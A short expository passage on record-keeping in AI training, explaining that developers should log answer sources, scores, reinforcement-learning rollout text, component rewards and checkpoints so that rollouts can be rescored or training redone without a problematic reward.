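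Developers need to record where each answer came from as well as how it scored. For reinforcement learning, they also need to keep the text of each rollout, the separate rewards that made up its score and regular checkpoints. With these records, they can rescore old rollouts after changing a reward, or retrain from a checkpoint without that reward, even if they can't trace a habit to any single rollout.
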